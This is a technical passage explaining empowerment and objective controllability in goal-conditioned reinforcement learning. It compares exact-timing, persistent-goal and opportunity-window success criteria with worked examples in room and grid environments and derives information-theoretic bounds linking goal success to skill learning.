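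Open-loop sequences and closed-loop skills give the same values here. Over one step, the hall is best because it has a door on each side. Over two steps, the study is best because the robot can reach all three rooms from there with certainty, since the door sticks only on the way in. Over a long enough horizon, the robot can get from any room to any other, so the rooms are equally good.

The last row shows another example of the Tragedy of the Greek Gods. Salge and colleagues note that an agent with 100 steps in the ten-by-ten maze can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere.

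A horizon that is too short has the opposite fault. In the grid world with the pushable box, an agent too far away to reach the box within K steps gets the same score as if there were no box.

Computation also limits K. With five actions there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences of ten steps. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut called impoverished empowerment, by Tom Anthony and his co-workers. It examines all the short sequences from a state, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and starts again from where those end. Without noise, the method treats two neighbouring squares as no more alike than two at opposite ends of the maze. A little noise helps because the outcomes of sequences that end close together then overlap, so the method favours sequences that end far apart.

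A discount factor replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. Suppose one room has two exits, and another has a corridor that leads, one step later, to four exits. Each exit leads to a different place, where the agent then stays. With K = 1, the first room scores 1 bit and the second 0. With K = 2, the first still scores 1 bit and the second scores 2. The discounted formula of Ji, Levine and colleagues gives the first room γ bits and the second 2γ². The second room scores higher only if γ is above 0.5, so the ranking still depends on which γ someone chooses.

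The designer has to choose the horizon K based on what the score is for, because the environment doesn't determine it. Even the length of a step is usually a modelling decision. If a designer describes the same robot in half-second steps instead of one-second steps, K has to double to cover the same stretch of time. The choice could depend on, for example, how much time the robot will have once somebody needs it. With one step's notice it should wait in the hall, and with two it should wait in the study.

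## How is objective controllability defined over several steps?

A multi-step version of objective controllability needs a horizon and a rule for scoring the agent's path. Over one step, an agent that has to reach the study either ends up there or doesn't. Over several steps, it can also arrive early and have to leave again, pass through on its way somewhere else, or arrive a step too late. Whether these count as success depends on the task.

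Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues identify three such rules in the literature on goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains one agent to reach whatever goal it is given. Under all three, the agent scores only for visiting the goal, not for coming close. The choice between them can change both what the agent should do and which state gives it the most control, though researchers often treat it as a minor modelling decision.

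### Three criteria for reaching a goal

J(s,g;g′) is again the agent's score for goal g when it starts in s and pursues g′, and P_g′ denotes the probabilities in that case.

**Exact timing, ET(K)**, counts only where the agent is at step K:

J(s,g;g′) = P_g′(S_K = g).

A timed goal requires the agent to be in a given state at a given time, just as a passenger who reaches the corner early but wanders off before the car comes misses a scheduled pickup. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021) use timed goals in a learning program where a higher level tells a lower one which state to reach and when to be there. Earlier programs of this type specified only the state, and they struggled when the environment had moving parts that the agent couldn't control.

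**A persistent goal, Pe(γ)**, gives a reward of 1−γ for every visit and discounts later visits:

J(s,g;g′) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹ P_g′(S_t = g), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

This suits an autopilot that has to reach a setting and hold it. *A tale of two goals* (2025) gives the example of balancing a pole, which must stay upright until the episode ends. If the process always lasts at least one step, the factor 1−γ makes the score the probability that the agent is in g at a random stopping time.

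**An opportunity window, OW(K,γ)**, rewards only the first visit, and only if it comes within K steps. If T_g is the first step, from step 1 on, at which the agent is in g, then

J(s,g;g′) = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ P_g′(T_g = t), summed over t = 1, …, K.

An example is submitting a paper before a deadline. Submitting it again earns nothing, and if γ is below 1, submitting it sooner is better.

The starting position never counts as a visit. If the robot starts in the hall and its goal is the hall, it has to be there again after it acts. The list of criteria isn't complete, since one could also reward every visit within a window and none after it.

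The definitions agree when only the first step counts. ET(1) and OW(1,γ) both give the probability of being in g at step 1. So do Pe(0) and OW(K,0), because a discount factor of zero removes everything after the first step. All four reduce to the one-step task from *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, so all the multi-step versions extend the one-step C*.

### From success to control

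Goal sensitivity C is still the average gain from pursuing the true goal rather than a random one, and C* is still its maximum. Each criterion has its own J and therefore its own C*. The policy can depend on the states it encounters and, if there is a deadline, on how many steps are left.

For ET and Pe, the link between success and control is the same as over one step. The agent is in exactly one state at step K, and in exactly one state at a random stopping time, so its scores for all N_s goals again add up to 1, whatever it is pursuing, and

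J = C + 1/N_s.

This is the first part of a theorem by Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues. It means that, under ET or Pe, a policy has the most control if and only if it is the best at reaching a random goal.

ET(2) passes the test that some versions of empowerment failed. In World 1, where the agent can see which room it has landed in and then choose its final state, C* is 0.2. In World 2, where chance has already determined the final state, C* is 0. Copying the room into the next action doesn't help in World 2, because the score depends on the agent's final state and not on what its actions reveal.

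In the row of three rooms, with the sticky door between the hall and the study, C* comes out as follows:

| | kitchen | hall | study |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| ET(2) | 0.600 | 0.653 | 0.667 |
| Pe(0.5) | 0.481 | 0.630 | 0.500 |

ET(2) ranks the study first and Pe(0.5) ranks the hall first, and changing the horizon doesn't make them agree. Under ET, the study is the best room for every K from 2 upwards because, as with two-step empowerment, the door sticks only on the way in. Under Pe, the hall is the best room for every γ below 1 because Pe gives more weight to early arrival. Getting from the hall to the study takes 1.25 steps on average, while getting from the study to the kitchen always takes two.

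### The river

The criteria can also prescribe different actions for reaching a single goal. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues prove this with an agent that has to cross a river. It can jump from where it stands, with a small chance of success. It can walk one step along the bank to a spot where the jump is easier. Or it can walk past that spot to a bridge, which is completely safe but gets it across only at step 3. The agent can't recover from a failed jump, and once it gets across, it stays there.

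Suppose the jump succeeds with probability 0.08 from the first spot and 0.2 from the second, K is 2 and γ is 0.35. Each plan then has these scores:

| | Pe(0.35) | ET(2) | OW(2, 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jump at once | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.08** |
| walk one step, then jump | 0.07 | **0.20** | 0.07 |
| take the bridge | **0.1225** | 0 | 0 |

Under Pe, the agent should take the bridge. Arriving two steps later than it could have multiplies its reward by 0.35² = 0.1225, but that is still better than a jump that works 8% of the time. Under ET, the bridge is useless because the agent would still be on it at step 2. Arriving early earns nothing extra, so the agent should walk to the better spot and jump from there. Under OW, the bridge is also too slow, but arriving earlier earns more. The agent should jump at once, because waiting for the better jump gives 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, slightly less than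 0.08.

If ε₁ and ε₂ are the chances of success from the two spots, the three criteria call for three different plans whenever

max(√ε₁, ε₂) < γ < ε₁/ε₂ < 1.

With 0.08 and 0.2, the three criteria each pick out a different plan only if γ lies between 0.283 and 0.4. Below that range, jumping at once is best under both Pe and OW. Above it, the second spot is best under both OW and ET. When K = 2, no γ below 1 makes all three agree. With K = 3 and γ = 0.35, the bridge is the best plan under every criterion because the agent has time to cross it.

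A plan that is best under one criterion can score poorly under another. The best plan for Pe scores zero under both other criteria. The best plan for ET scores 0.07 under Pe, a little over half of what the bridge would score.

Many learning algorithms have one of the criteria built in. Contrastive RL, which learns which states tend to follow from a given state and action, relies on the link between Pe and the discounted future. Hindsight Experience Replay learns from failed attempts by treating a state the agent reached as its goal. Its simplest version uses the last state of a K-step attempt, which comes close to ET(K). Goal GAN, which generates goals for an agent to practise on, uses the probability of reaching a goal within K steps, so it fits OW. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that using different criteria in training and testing may greatly reduce performance. They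 infer this from how the algorithms work and from the river example, not from experiments with trained agents.

### When the same policy is best under several criteria

They also give four conditions under which the choice matters less.

Suppose the deadline K is random, with probability (1−γ)γᵗ⁻¹ that K = t, and the agent doesn't know its value. Averaging the ET score over these deadlines gives the formula for Pe(γ), term by term. Each policy therefore scores the same under both criteria, so the best policies and C* are the same too.

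The agent must not know the deadline. At the river with γ = 0.35, the deadline is one step with probability 0.65, two steps with probability 0.2275, and three or more with probability 0.1225. An agent that knew the deadline could choose the best plan each time and would succeed with probability 0.65 × 0.08 + 0.2275 × 0.2 + 0.1225 = 0.22. An agent that doesn't know the deadline does best by always heading for the bridge, and succeeds with probability 0.1225.

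**An unlimited window.** OW(∞,γ) rewards only the first visit and Pe(γ) rewards all of them, yet the same stationary policies (those that don't depend on the time) are optimal for both. When an agent that is pursuing g first arrives there, Pe gives it 1−γ, and from then on its task is to get back to g, whichever way it came. Working this out gives

J_Pe(s,g) = (1−γ) J_OW(s,g) / (1 − γ J_OW(g,g)),

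where J_OW(s,g) is the score for reaching g from s and J_OW(g,g) is the score for returning to g after a visit. Raising either of them raises J_Pe. An optimal policy for OW maximises both at once, so it is optimal for Pe as well, and the same argument works in reverse. If the agent can simply stay at the goal, J_OW(g,g) is 1 and the two scores are equal.

As γ approaches 1, the two criteria turn into familiar problems. Pe becomes the share of its time that the agent spends at the goal in the long run. OW(∞,γ) comes down to getting there in the fewest steps on average, because for a small ε = 1−γ,

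J_OW(s,g) ≈ 1 + ε − ε E[T_g].

For the robot going from the hall to the study with γ = 0.99, this gives 1.01 − 0.0125 = 0.9975. The approximation works only when ε times the average arrival time is small, so it doesn't apply to jumping the river, where the agent may never arrive and the average is infinite.

The long-run limit has the same drawback as a very large K. If the agent can get from any state to any other, its starting point doesn't affect the share of time it can eventually spend at a goal. C* for Pe therefore approaches the same value in every state, which is 0.667 in the three rooms.

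**A deterministic environment.** At the river, the agent has to trade speed against reliability. If actions always have the same result, there is nothing to trade, and each route simply takes a certain number of steps. Suppose the agent needs T steps to reach the goal and R steps to return to it after a visit. Its score under OW is γᵀ⁻¹ if T is at most K and zero otherwise, and its score under Pe is

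(1−γ) γᵀ⁻¹ / (1 − γᴿ).

Shortening the route or the return never lowers either score, so the shortest-path policy is optimal for both criteria, for any K and any γ strictly between 0 and 1. This result applies to some standard benchmarks for goal-reaching agents because those benchmarks are deterministic.

It doesn't cover ET, because an agent that takes the shortest path may arrive before step K and, if it can't stay there, may have moved on by then.

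If the agent can always stay where it is, and γ is 1 so that reaching the goal sooner doesn't raise the score, ET(K) and OW(K,1) have the same best attainable score for every goal. An agent that is at the goal at step K must have reached it within K steps, so the best ET score can't be higher than the best OW score. It can't be lower either, because any policy that reaches the goal within the window can be changed to wait there until step K. Changing an optimal OW policy in this way gives a policy that is optimal for both.

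The condition that γ = 1 is needed even when the agent can wait at the goal. In the river example, the agent can wait once it is across, but with γ = 0.35 the best plan under OW still differs from the best plan under ET. With γ = 1, the second spot is best under both criteria, with a score of 0.2. The agent must also be able to stay at the goal every time, because an agent that sometimes drifts off it can succeed under OW and still fail under ET.

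### A five-by-five grid

A grid of 25 cells shows how much a waiting action can matter. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay, and pushing against a wall leaves it where it is. Everything is deterministic, so C* for ET(K) is (n−1)/25, where n is the number of cells the agent can occupy at step K.

In two steps from the centre, the agent can be in the centre itself, in the four neighbouring cells, or in the eight cells that are two moves away. That makes 13. From a corner it can be in only 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Longer horizons first widen the gap and then close it:

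| | cells from the centre | C* | cells from a corner | C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET(1) | 5 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.08 |
| ET(2) | 13 | 0.48 | 6 | 0.20 |
| ET(4) | 25 | 0.96 | 15 | 0.56 |
| ET(8) | 25 | 0.96 | 25 | 0.96 |

Pe has no such cut-off. A cell d moves away contributes γᵈ⁻¹, so every cell in the grid adds to the sum over goals. With γ = 0.5, C* is 0.42 in the centre and 0.22 in a corner. From a corner, the opposite corner is eight moves away and adds only 1/128 to the sum.

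Without the stay action, the agent has to move at every step. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, each move changes the colour under the agent, so after two moves it is back on its starting colour. It can then be in any of 9 cells, the centre or the eight cells two moves away, and C* for ET(2) falls from 0.48 to 0.32. The agent can no longer be in any of the four neighbouring cells at step 2, although they are only one move from the centre.

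Under OW(2,1), the agent's best success rate is still 13/25, or 0.52, because it can reach any of the four neighbours at step 1 and any of the other nine cells at step 2. Under ET(2), the best rate drops from 0.52 to 0.36. In the corner, even ET gives the same result as before, because pushing against the wall keeps the agent in place, as a stay action would.

### Control under an opportunity window

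Under OW, the link between success and control is weaker. An agent can visit several states in one window, so its scores for the different goals no longer add up to 1. For example, an agent that walks from the centre of the grid to a cell two moves away passes through a neighbouring cell, so it would also have succeeded if that cell had been the goal.

This affects C, which one can rearrange as

C(s) = (1/N_s²) Σ_g′ [ N_s J(s,g′;g′) − Σ_g J(s,g;g′) ].

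The first term in the bracket rewards the agent for reaching the goal it is pursuing. The second subtracts its total score over all the goals. For ET and Pe this total is always 1, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. For OW it is the average number of different states the agent visits within the window, with later ones discounted. Under OW, a policy that maximises control therefore avoids passing through other states on the way to its goal, even though visiting them makes no difference to success.

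What remains is a bound. For OW, and for any other criterion whose rewards are never negative, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that

J ≥ C × N_s/(N_s − 1).

To prove the bound, suppose the agent pursues a randomly drawn goal. That goal is the true one with probability 1/N_s, and the score can't be negative otherwise, so the agent scores at least J/N_s on average. C is J minus that average score, so C is at most J − J/N_s, and rearranging gives the bound.

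For OW, the bound can be made slightly tighter. After its first step the agent is always in some state, and it scores 1 for that state as a goal. The scores over all goals therefore sum to at least 1, which gives J ≥ C + 1/N_s. For ET and Pe, the two sides are equal.

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues show that the policy with the most control is not always the best one. Their example is an environment with four states, s, T, g1 and g2, and a window of two steps with γ = 1. From s, the best policy reaches g2 through g1. Another policy, which uses a separate action for g2, is less successful but has a higher goal sensitivity.

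As an example of the conflict, suppose the agent in s can stay there, go to T or go to g1, each with certainty, and can go from g1 to g2 with certainty. The separate action takes it from s directly to g2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to T, which it can't leave.

| route to g2 | success when the goal is g2 | J | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| through g1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6875 |
| directly | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.725 |

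An agent that goes through g1 always reaches its goal. But it visits g1 whether its goal is g1 or g2, so it is harder to tell its goal from whether it reaches g1. The direct route makes the two goals easier to tell apart but fails one time in ten. It gives more control than going through g1 if it works more than 75% of the time, although its success rate is lower unless it always works.

The last part of the theorem limits how much success a policy can lose by maximising control instead:

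J* − J ≤ 1 − C* × N_s/(N_s − 1).

In the four-state example, the bound on the loss is 0.033 and the actual loss is 0.025. If C* has its highest possible value, 1 − 1/N_s, the bound is zero, so maximising control causes no loss.

The bound is loose when C* is small. In the centre of the grid with the stay action, C* for OW(2,1) is 0.467, so the bound allows a loss of 0.51, almost as large as the best possible success rate, J*, of 0.52. The policy with the most control actually reaches all 13 cells and loses nothing. The gap arises because the proof replaces J* with 1, the highest value it could have. Comparing the actual J* of 0.52 with the guaranteed J of 0.487 reduces the possible loss to 0.033.

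The theorem compares policies that start from the same state. It doesn't promise that C* ranks different states by how well an agent can do from them, and under OW it may not. In the row of three rooms, OW(2,1) gives

| | kitchen | hall | study |
|---|---|---|---|
| best success rate, J* | 0.933 | 0.987 | 1 |
| C* | 0.511 | 0.636 | 0.556 |

The same policy maximises success and control in each room, but the best room under J* is not the best under C*. A robot in the study can reach any room within two steps, but it can get to the kitchen only through the hall, which lowers the study's C*. J* is the right score for deciding where the robot should wait for a request that it must fulfil within two steps.

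## When do the two agree over several steps?

Over one step, empowerment and objective controllability put states in the same order whenever actions have certain results. Over several steps this is still true, provided that both measures look at the same moment. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in any deterministic environment

E_K(s) = log₂(1 + N_s C*_ET(s,K)),

where E_K is K-step empowerment and C*_ET is objective controllability under exact timing, which counts only where the agent is at step K.

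Without randomness, each sequence of K actions leads from s to exactly one state. Let n be the number of different states that the agent can be in at step K. The best policy always reaches each of these n states when it is the goal, and never reaches any other goal, so J* = n/N_s and C* = (n − 1)/N_s. The K-step empowerment is log₂ n, because the actions determine the final state and the agent can make the n states equally likely. Since n = 1 + N_s C*, the empowerment equals log₂(1 + N_s C*), which proves the formula.

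In the five-by-five grid, two steps give these values:

| | cells possible at step 2 | C*_ET | empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre | 13 | 0.48 | 3.70 |
| corner | 6 | 0.20 | 2.58 |
| centre, without the stay action | 9 | 0.32 | 3.17 |

For the centre, 1 + 25 × 0.48 = 13 and log₂ 13 = 3.70. Because there is no noise here, empowerment is log₂ n whether it uses fixed sequences, policies that react to the history, or skills.

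The formula doesn't carry over to persistent goals and the discounted future, because a random stopping time makes the outcome uncertain even when every action has a certain result. This affects the earlier comparison between the room with two exits and the room whose corridor leads, one step later, to four exits. If the process always lasts at least one step, the first room has an empowerment of 1 bit. From the second, the process stops in the corridor with probability 1−γ, and otherwise the final state identifies which of the four exits the agent took, so the empowerment is 2γ bits. Under Pe(γ), the best scores for all goals add up to 2 in the first room and 1 + 3γ in the second. The second room has the higher empowerment if γ is above 1/2 and the higher C* if γ is above 1/3, so at γ = 0.4 the measures rank the rooms in opposite orders.

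### Skills in place of actions

When actions have random results, C* is still an upper bound on empowerment, as it was over one step. The same argument works for K steps if skills replace actions.

Let r(g) be the highest probability with which any policy can be in g at step K. A skill is a policy, so no skill is in g at step K with a probability above r(g). Adding up r(g) over all states gives N_s J*, which is 1 + N_s C*_ET. The rest of the one-step proof needs no change, and the result is

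max I(Z; S_K | S₀ = s) ≤ log₂(1 + N_s C*_ET(s,K))

in any finite environment. A skill that remembers everything it has seen can't get round this limit. If the agent sees the whole state, remembering the past doesn't help it to reach a single goal at step K, so the best policy needs only the current state and the time.

The quantity between the two sides is the maximal leakage from the skill's label to the final state. Issa and colleagues show that leakage depends on which inputs are used but not on how often they are used, so the limit holds however the agent picks its skills. They also show that mutual information equals leakage exactly when two conditions hold. Any two skills that can both end in some state must end there with the same probability, and the total probability of choosing a skill that can end in a given state must be the same for every possible final state. To reach the limit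 set by C*, the agent also needs, for each goal, a skill as good as the best policy for that goal.

For the robot in the row of three rooms with the sticky study door, the limit is fairly close over two steps:

| two steps | C*_ET | upper limit (bits) | empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 0.600 | 1.49 | 1.34 |
| hall | 0.653 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| study | 0.667 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The study reaches the limit because the robot can get from there to any room with certainty.

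For persistent goals, r(g) becomes the best score for g under Pe(γ). These scores add up to 1 + N_s C*_Pe, so the information that a skill's label carries about the discounted future is at most log₂(1 + N_s C*_Pe). The limit is lower under the definition of Ji, Levine and colleagues, which lets the process stop before the agent has moved. This happens with probability 1−γ, and the outcome then contains no information about the skill, so the limit becomes γ log₂(1 + N_s C*_Pe).

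Even with an upper limit, the measures can rank states differently. Room X has two reliable actions, and room Y has four that each work 60% of the time. The measures ranked these rooms in opposite orders over one step. If the four outcomes are places the agent can't leave, each room keeps its one-step scores at every K, so the disagreement remains. More time reduces the effect of noise only if the agent can try again, as it can at the sticky door.

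### Which definitions stay within the limit

Open-loop empowerment stays within the limit because it never exceeds the skill-based value. The other multi-step definitions need checking. The table uses the two five-state worlds and the row of three rooms with a reliable door, starting in the kitchen.

| two-step value in bits | World 1 | World 2 | three rooms, reliable door |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper limit from C*_ET | 1 | 0 | 1.58 |
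| open-loop | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| skills, final state | 1 | 0 | 1.58 |
| history-dependent policies | 1 | **1** | 1.58 |
| directed information | 1 | 0 | **2.32** |

The history-dependent formula breaks the limit in World 2, where it gives a full bit of empowerment although C* is zero.

Directed information passes in both worlds but fails in the three rooms, where nothing is random, because it counts whole paths. It does obey a different limit, since the proof above also holds when the outcome is the whole path instead of the final state, with a goal such as "go to the hall and then back to the kitchen". The best success rates for the five possible paths add up to 5, so the limit is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In general, control over an outcome limits the information that skills can carry about that same outcome.

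### The goal as a message

So far, both measures have described the best an agent could do. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues also connect success and information for one particular policy, which may be far from optimal. They treat the goal as a message. Someone draws a goal G at random and tells the agent, the agent pursues it, and a receiver who sees only the final state tries to infer G. The final state is the state at step K for ET(K) and the state at the random stopping time for Pe(γ).

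The receiver could simply guess that the goal was the state where the agent ended up. This guess is right whenever the agent succeeds, so its success rate is J, which is C + 1/N_s. Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain the receiver can still be. *Generalizations of Fano’s Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* states it as an exact maximum: if a guess among M values is wrong with probability at most e, the largest possible remaining uncertainty is h(e) + e log₂(M − 1), for e up to 1 − 1/M. The first term is the cost of finding out whether the guess was wrong. The second is the cost of finding out, when it was wrong, which of the other values was right. Since the receiver started with log₂ N_s bits of uncertainty,

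I(G;S′) ≥ log₂ N_s − h(J) − (1−J) log₂(N_s − 1),

where S′ is the state the receiver sees.

With six states and a success rate of 0.4, the receiver starts with 2.58 bits of uncertainty about the goal. After it sees the final state, up to 0.97 bits may remain about whether its guess is right, and up to 0.6 × log₂ 5 = 1.39 bits about which other goal it was if the guess is wrong. The final state must therefore carry at least 0.22 bits about the goal.

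The upper bound comes from finding the least uncertainty that could remain when the best guess is right with a given probability. Such bounds are called reverse-Fano inequalities. *The Interplay between Error, Total Variation, Alpha-Entropy and Guessing* (Rioul, 2023) derives both the Fano and reverse-Fano inequalities using "Robin Hood" operations, which take probability from a likelier value and give it to a less likely one. Such a transfer never lowers the entropy. With the probability of the best guess fixed, spreading the rest as evenly as possible therefore gives Fano's maximum, and concentrating it as much as possible gives the minimum.

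For six states, the two bounds are:

| success rate J | least information (bits) | most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

The range is wide in the middle because an agent can fail in different ways. Suppose it reaches any goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise lands in one of the other five states at random. The final state then carries 0.42 bits about the goal. Suppose instead that it can reach only three of the six states, each with certainty, and that it goes to a different one of them for each of the three goals it can't reach. It still succeeds half the time, but the receiver can always narrow the goal down to two candidates, so the final state carries 1.58 bits.

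Room Y has six states and a best success rate of 0.4. If the agent uses two different actions for the two goals it can't reach, the final state carries 0.38 bits of information about the goal. This is much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound, because the agent's failures come mostly from noise.

The upper bound holds only for consistent policies, meaning those that reach each goal at least as often when pursuing it as when pursuing another. Otherwise, the receiver may have a better guess of the goal than the state where the agent ended up. For example, suppose the robot in the hall has a reliable door and goes to the hall when told "kitchen", to the study when told "hall", and to the kitchen when told "study". It never succeeds, but a receiver who knows its policy can always work out the goal, so the final state carries 1.58 bits. The lower bound doesn't require consistency.

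For consistent policies there is also a simpler upper bound, I(G;S′) ≤ log₂(N_s J), which follows from the argument about leakage. It is slightly looser than the reverse-Fano bound (1.26 bits instead of 1.23 for a success rate of 0.4), and the two are equal when 1/J is a whole number. Turning it round gives

J ≥ 2^I / N_s.

If an agent's final state carries 1 bit of information about which of six goals it is pursuing, the agent must therefore succeed at least a third of the time.

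### When goals carry less than the capacity

An agent can have as much control as its environment allows and still transmit less goal information than its empowerment. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues show this with three states: a start, g1 and g2. From the start, one action leads to g1 and the other to g2. The empowerment is 1 bit because the agent can use the actions equally often. Each of the three states is equally likely to be the goal, but the agent can't reach the start and still has to act when the start is its goal. If it goes to g1 in that case, it ends up in g1 two times in three, and the final state carries h(1/3) = 0.92 bits about the goal. If it flips a coin instead, g1 and g2 become equally likely, but the added noise lowers the information to 0.67 bits.

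The loss arises because whoever sets the goals decides how often each one comes up, whereas under channel capacity the agent chooses how often to send each message. The same loss can occur with skills if there are only a few labels, all equally likely. In an example from Ji, Levine and colleagues, one of two skills never reaches a certain end state and the other reaches it half the time. Using the second skill 40% of the time gives 0.322 bits, compared with 0.311 bits for using both equally. Drawing labels from a continuous space avoids the loss, but this isn't possible with a finite list of goals.

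The loss is small if the agent spreads the unreachable goals evenly over the cells it can reach. From the centre of the grid, it can reach 13 of 25 cells in two steps. If it goes to a different reachable cell for each of the 12 other goals, the final state carries 3.68 bits about the goal, compared with an empowerment of 3.70. If it stays in the centre for all 12, the final state carries 2.72 bits. The success rate is 13/25 in both cases, so the difference of almost one bit comes entirely from what the agent does when it can't reach the goal.

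Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments, goal information can't exceed K-step empowerment. If empowerment is defined through skills, the bound also holds in noisy environments, because a goal, like a skill, is a label that picks out a policy.

### Matching skills to goals

These bounds are relevant to a practical method called mutual information skill learning. The agent first practises without goals. It draws a label uniformly at random, follows the corresponding skill, and learns to make the label recoverable from what happened, which amounts to learning to increase its effective empowerment. When the agent is later given a goal g, a mapping f(g) selects the skill to use.

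Researchers have found that skills learned in this way help agents to reach goals, but it isn't obvious why. The training makes skills easy for an observer to recognise, and a recognisable skill need not be a useful one. Earlier theory covered only particular pairs of training objective and task. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues give a more general answer in two steps. Success at reaching goals is bounded by the information that the outcome carries about the goal, and this in turn is close to the information that the outcome carries about the skill. The answer depends on choosing the outcome to suit the task:

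| how the task scores success | what the skill's label should be recoverable from | bounds |
|---|---|---|
| exact timing, ET(K) | the state at step K | lower and upper |
| persistent goal, Pe(γ) | the state at a random stopping time | lower and upper |
| opportunity window, OW(K,γ) | the discounted time of the first visit to every state | lower only, in general |

For someone training an agent, the upper bound on information matters more than the lower one. It implies that an agent that transmits a lot of information must have a lot of control, which justifies training for information. The lower bound implies the converse, that an agent with a lot of control must transmit a lot of information.

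The guarantee can be weak, however. In room Y, 0.38 bits of goal information guarantee a success rate of only 22%, when the actual rate is 40%. More information also doesn't always mean more success. In a room that offers both X's two reliable actions and Y's four unreliable ones, one agent might learn the reliable actions as skills and another the unreliable ones. The first agent transmits 1 bit and reaches a third of the six goals. The second transmits at most 0.40 bits but succeeds 40% of the time. Training that compared the two sets by their information would choose the reliable skills, which succeed less often.

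No existing training objective fits opportunity windows exactly, so Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues define a new outcome, the first-visit vector. Its entry for each state is γᵀ⁻¹ if the agent first visits that state at step T within the window, and 0 if it doesn't get there in time. Each entry is the agent's score if that state is the goal. With γ = 0.9 and a two-step window, a robot that stays in the hall for one step and then goes left into the kitchen scores 1 for the hall, 0.9 for the kitchen and 0 for the study.

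Goal sensitivity under OW is the average difference that pursuing a goal makes to that goal's own entry. Since each entry lies between 0 and 1, a large difference is possible only if pursuing different goals leads to noticeably different distributions of the whole vector. Pinsker's inequality, which relates such differences to information, then gives

I(G;F) ≥ 2C²/ln 2 ≈ 2.89 C² bits,

where F is the first-visit vector. (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues write 2C², which is the same bound with natural logarithms.) In the centre of the grid, with a two-step window and no discounting, the highest goal sensitivity is 0.467, so the bound promises 0.63 bits. A policy that achieves this sensitivity and stays in the centre for unreachable goals actually transmits 2.72 bits.

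The bound is also in the less useful direction, because a lot of information about first visits doesn't guarantee control. The paper derives an upper bound on this information under three further assumptions, but it is very loose. For a window of five steps and γ = 0.9, it multiplies C by more than 1,000. In a 25-cell grid, where the information can't exceed 4.64 bits anyway, the upper bound is informative only if C is below about 0.004. The paper leaves open which training objective suits opportunity windows best.

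Training on the state at step K also guarantees a minimum score over a window. A policy's score under OW(K,1) is at least its score under ET(K), and with discounting, its window score is at least γᴷ⁻¹ times its ET(K) score. If the policy is consistent under ET, its success within an undiscounted window is therefore at least 2^I/N_s, where I is the information that the state at step K carries about the goal. The agent may still miss goals that it can reach before step K but not at step K.

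### Different paths to the same place

Training on the whole path does not give this guarantee for exact timing. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues describe skills that take different routes to the same final state. Each skill can be identified perfectly from its route, so the training objective is at its maximum, but the agent has no control over where it ends up.

For example, an agent that starts in the centre of the grid could learn four skills, one for each direction, that take a single step and then return. The path carries 2 bits of information about the skill, but the state at step 2 carries none. Under ET(2), the agent succeeds only when the goal is the centre, which is 4% of the time, and its goal sensitivity is zero however it assigns skills to goals. Under OW(2,1), it succeeds 20% of the time because it can visit any of the four neighbouring cells and always revisits the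 centre.

An agent that trains on whole paths may learn skills with different endpoints, but its objective doesn't favour them over skills that take different paths to the same endpoint. If the task is to be in a particular state at a set time, it is safer to train on the state at that time.

### Goals that use skills unevenly

Even with the right outcome, training differs from use. Every skill is equally likely during training, but afterwards the goals determine how often the agent uses each one, so a skill that suits many goals comes up more often than a skill that suits one.

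Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues measure the imbalance by δ, the total variation distance between the two distributions. This is the share of use that would have to move from overused skills to underused ones to make them all equal. If there are no more skills than possible outcomes, the information during training and the information when the agent pursues goals differ by at most

h(δ) + δ log₂(N²(N−1)),

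where N is the number of possible outcomes. The difference is zero if every skill serves the same number of goals.

Suppose the agent in the centre of the grid has learned 13 skills, one for each cell it can reach in two steps. During training, the final state carries 3.70 bits about the skill. Spreading the 25 goals over the skills as evenly as possible gives δ = 0.04. The formula allows a difference of 0.74 bits, and the actual difference is 0.02 bits. If the agent instead uses the "stay" skill for every unreachable goal, δ is 0.44. The formula then allows a difference of more than 7 bits, which is more than the final state could carry, and the actual difference is 0.98 bits.

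Uneven skill use lowers this agent's information by almost a bit but doesn't reduce its success, because the goals that share the "stay" skill are ones it can't reach anyway. A high δ is therefore a reason to look more closely, not proof of a problem. It matters more when an agent has learned many skills but needs only a few of them for its goals. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues suggest measuring δ for this reason, and point out that learning more skills may not help if the agent rarely selects the new ones.

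### What the theorems assume

*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* contains no experiments. Its advice to match the training objective to the task follows from the bounds. Whether a mismatch does much harm in practice depends on which skills a learning algorithm finds, and the bounds don't determine that.

Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. One is that the mapping from goals to skills is deterministic. If an agent sometimes picks a different skill for the same goal, this only adds some entropy to the calculation. If some goals are more likely than others, the entropy of the goals replaces log₂ N_s in the bounds, and the upper bound then also needs the stricter form of consistency.

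The assumption that every goal is a complete state is harder to drop. A robot's skills could differ only in which lamps they switch on. Such skills would score well in training but be useless to someone who just wants the robot in the kitchen. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues suggest measuring only the information a skill carries about the relevant part of the outcome, which here is the room the robot ends up in.

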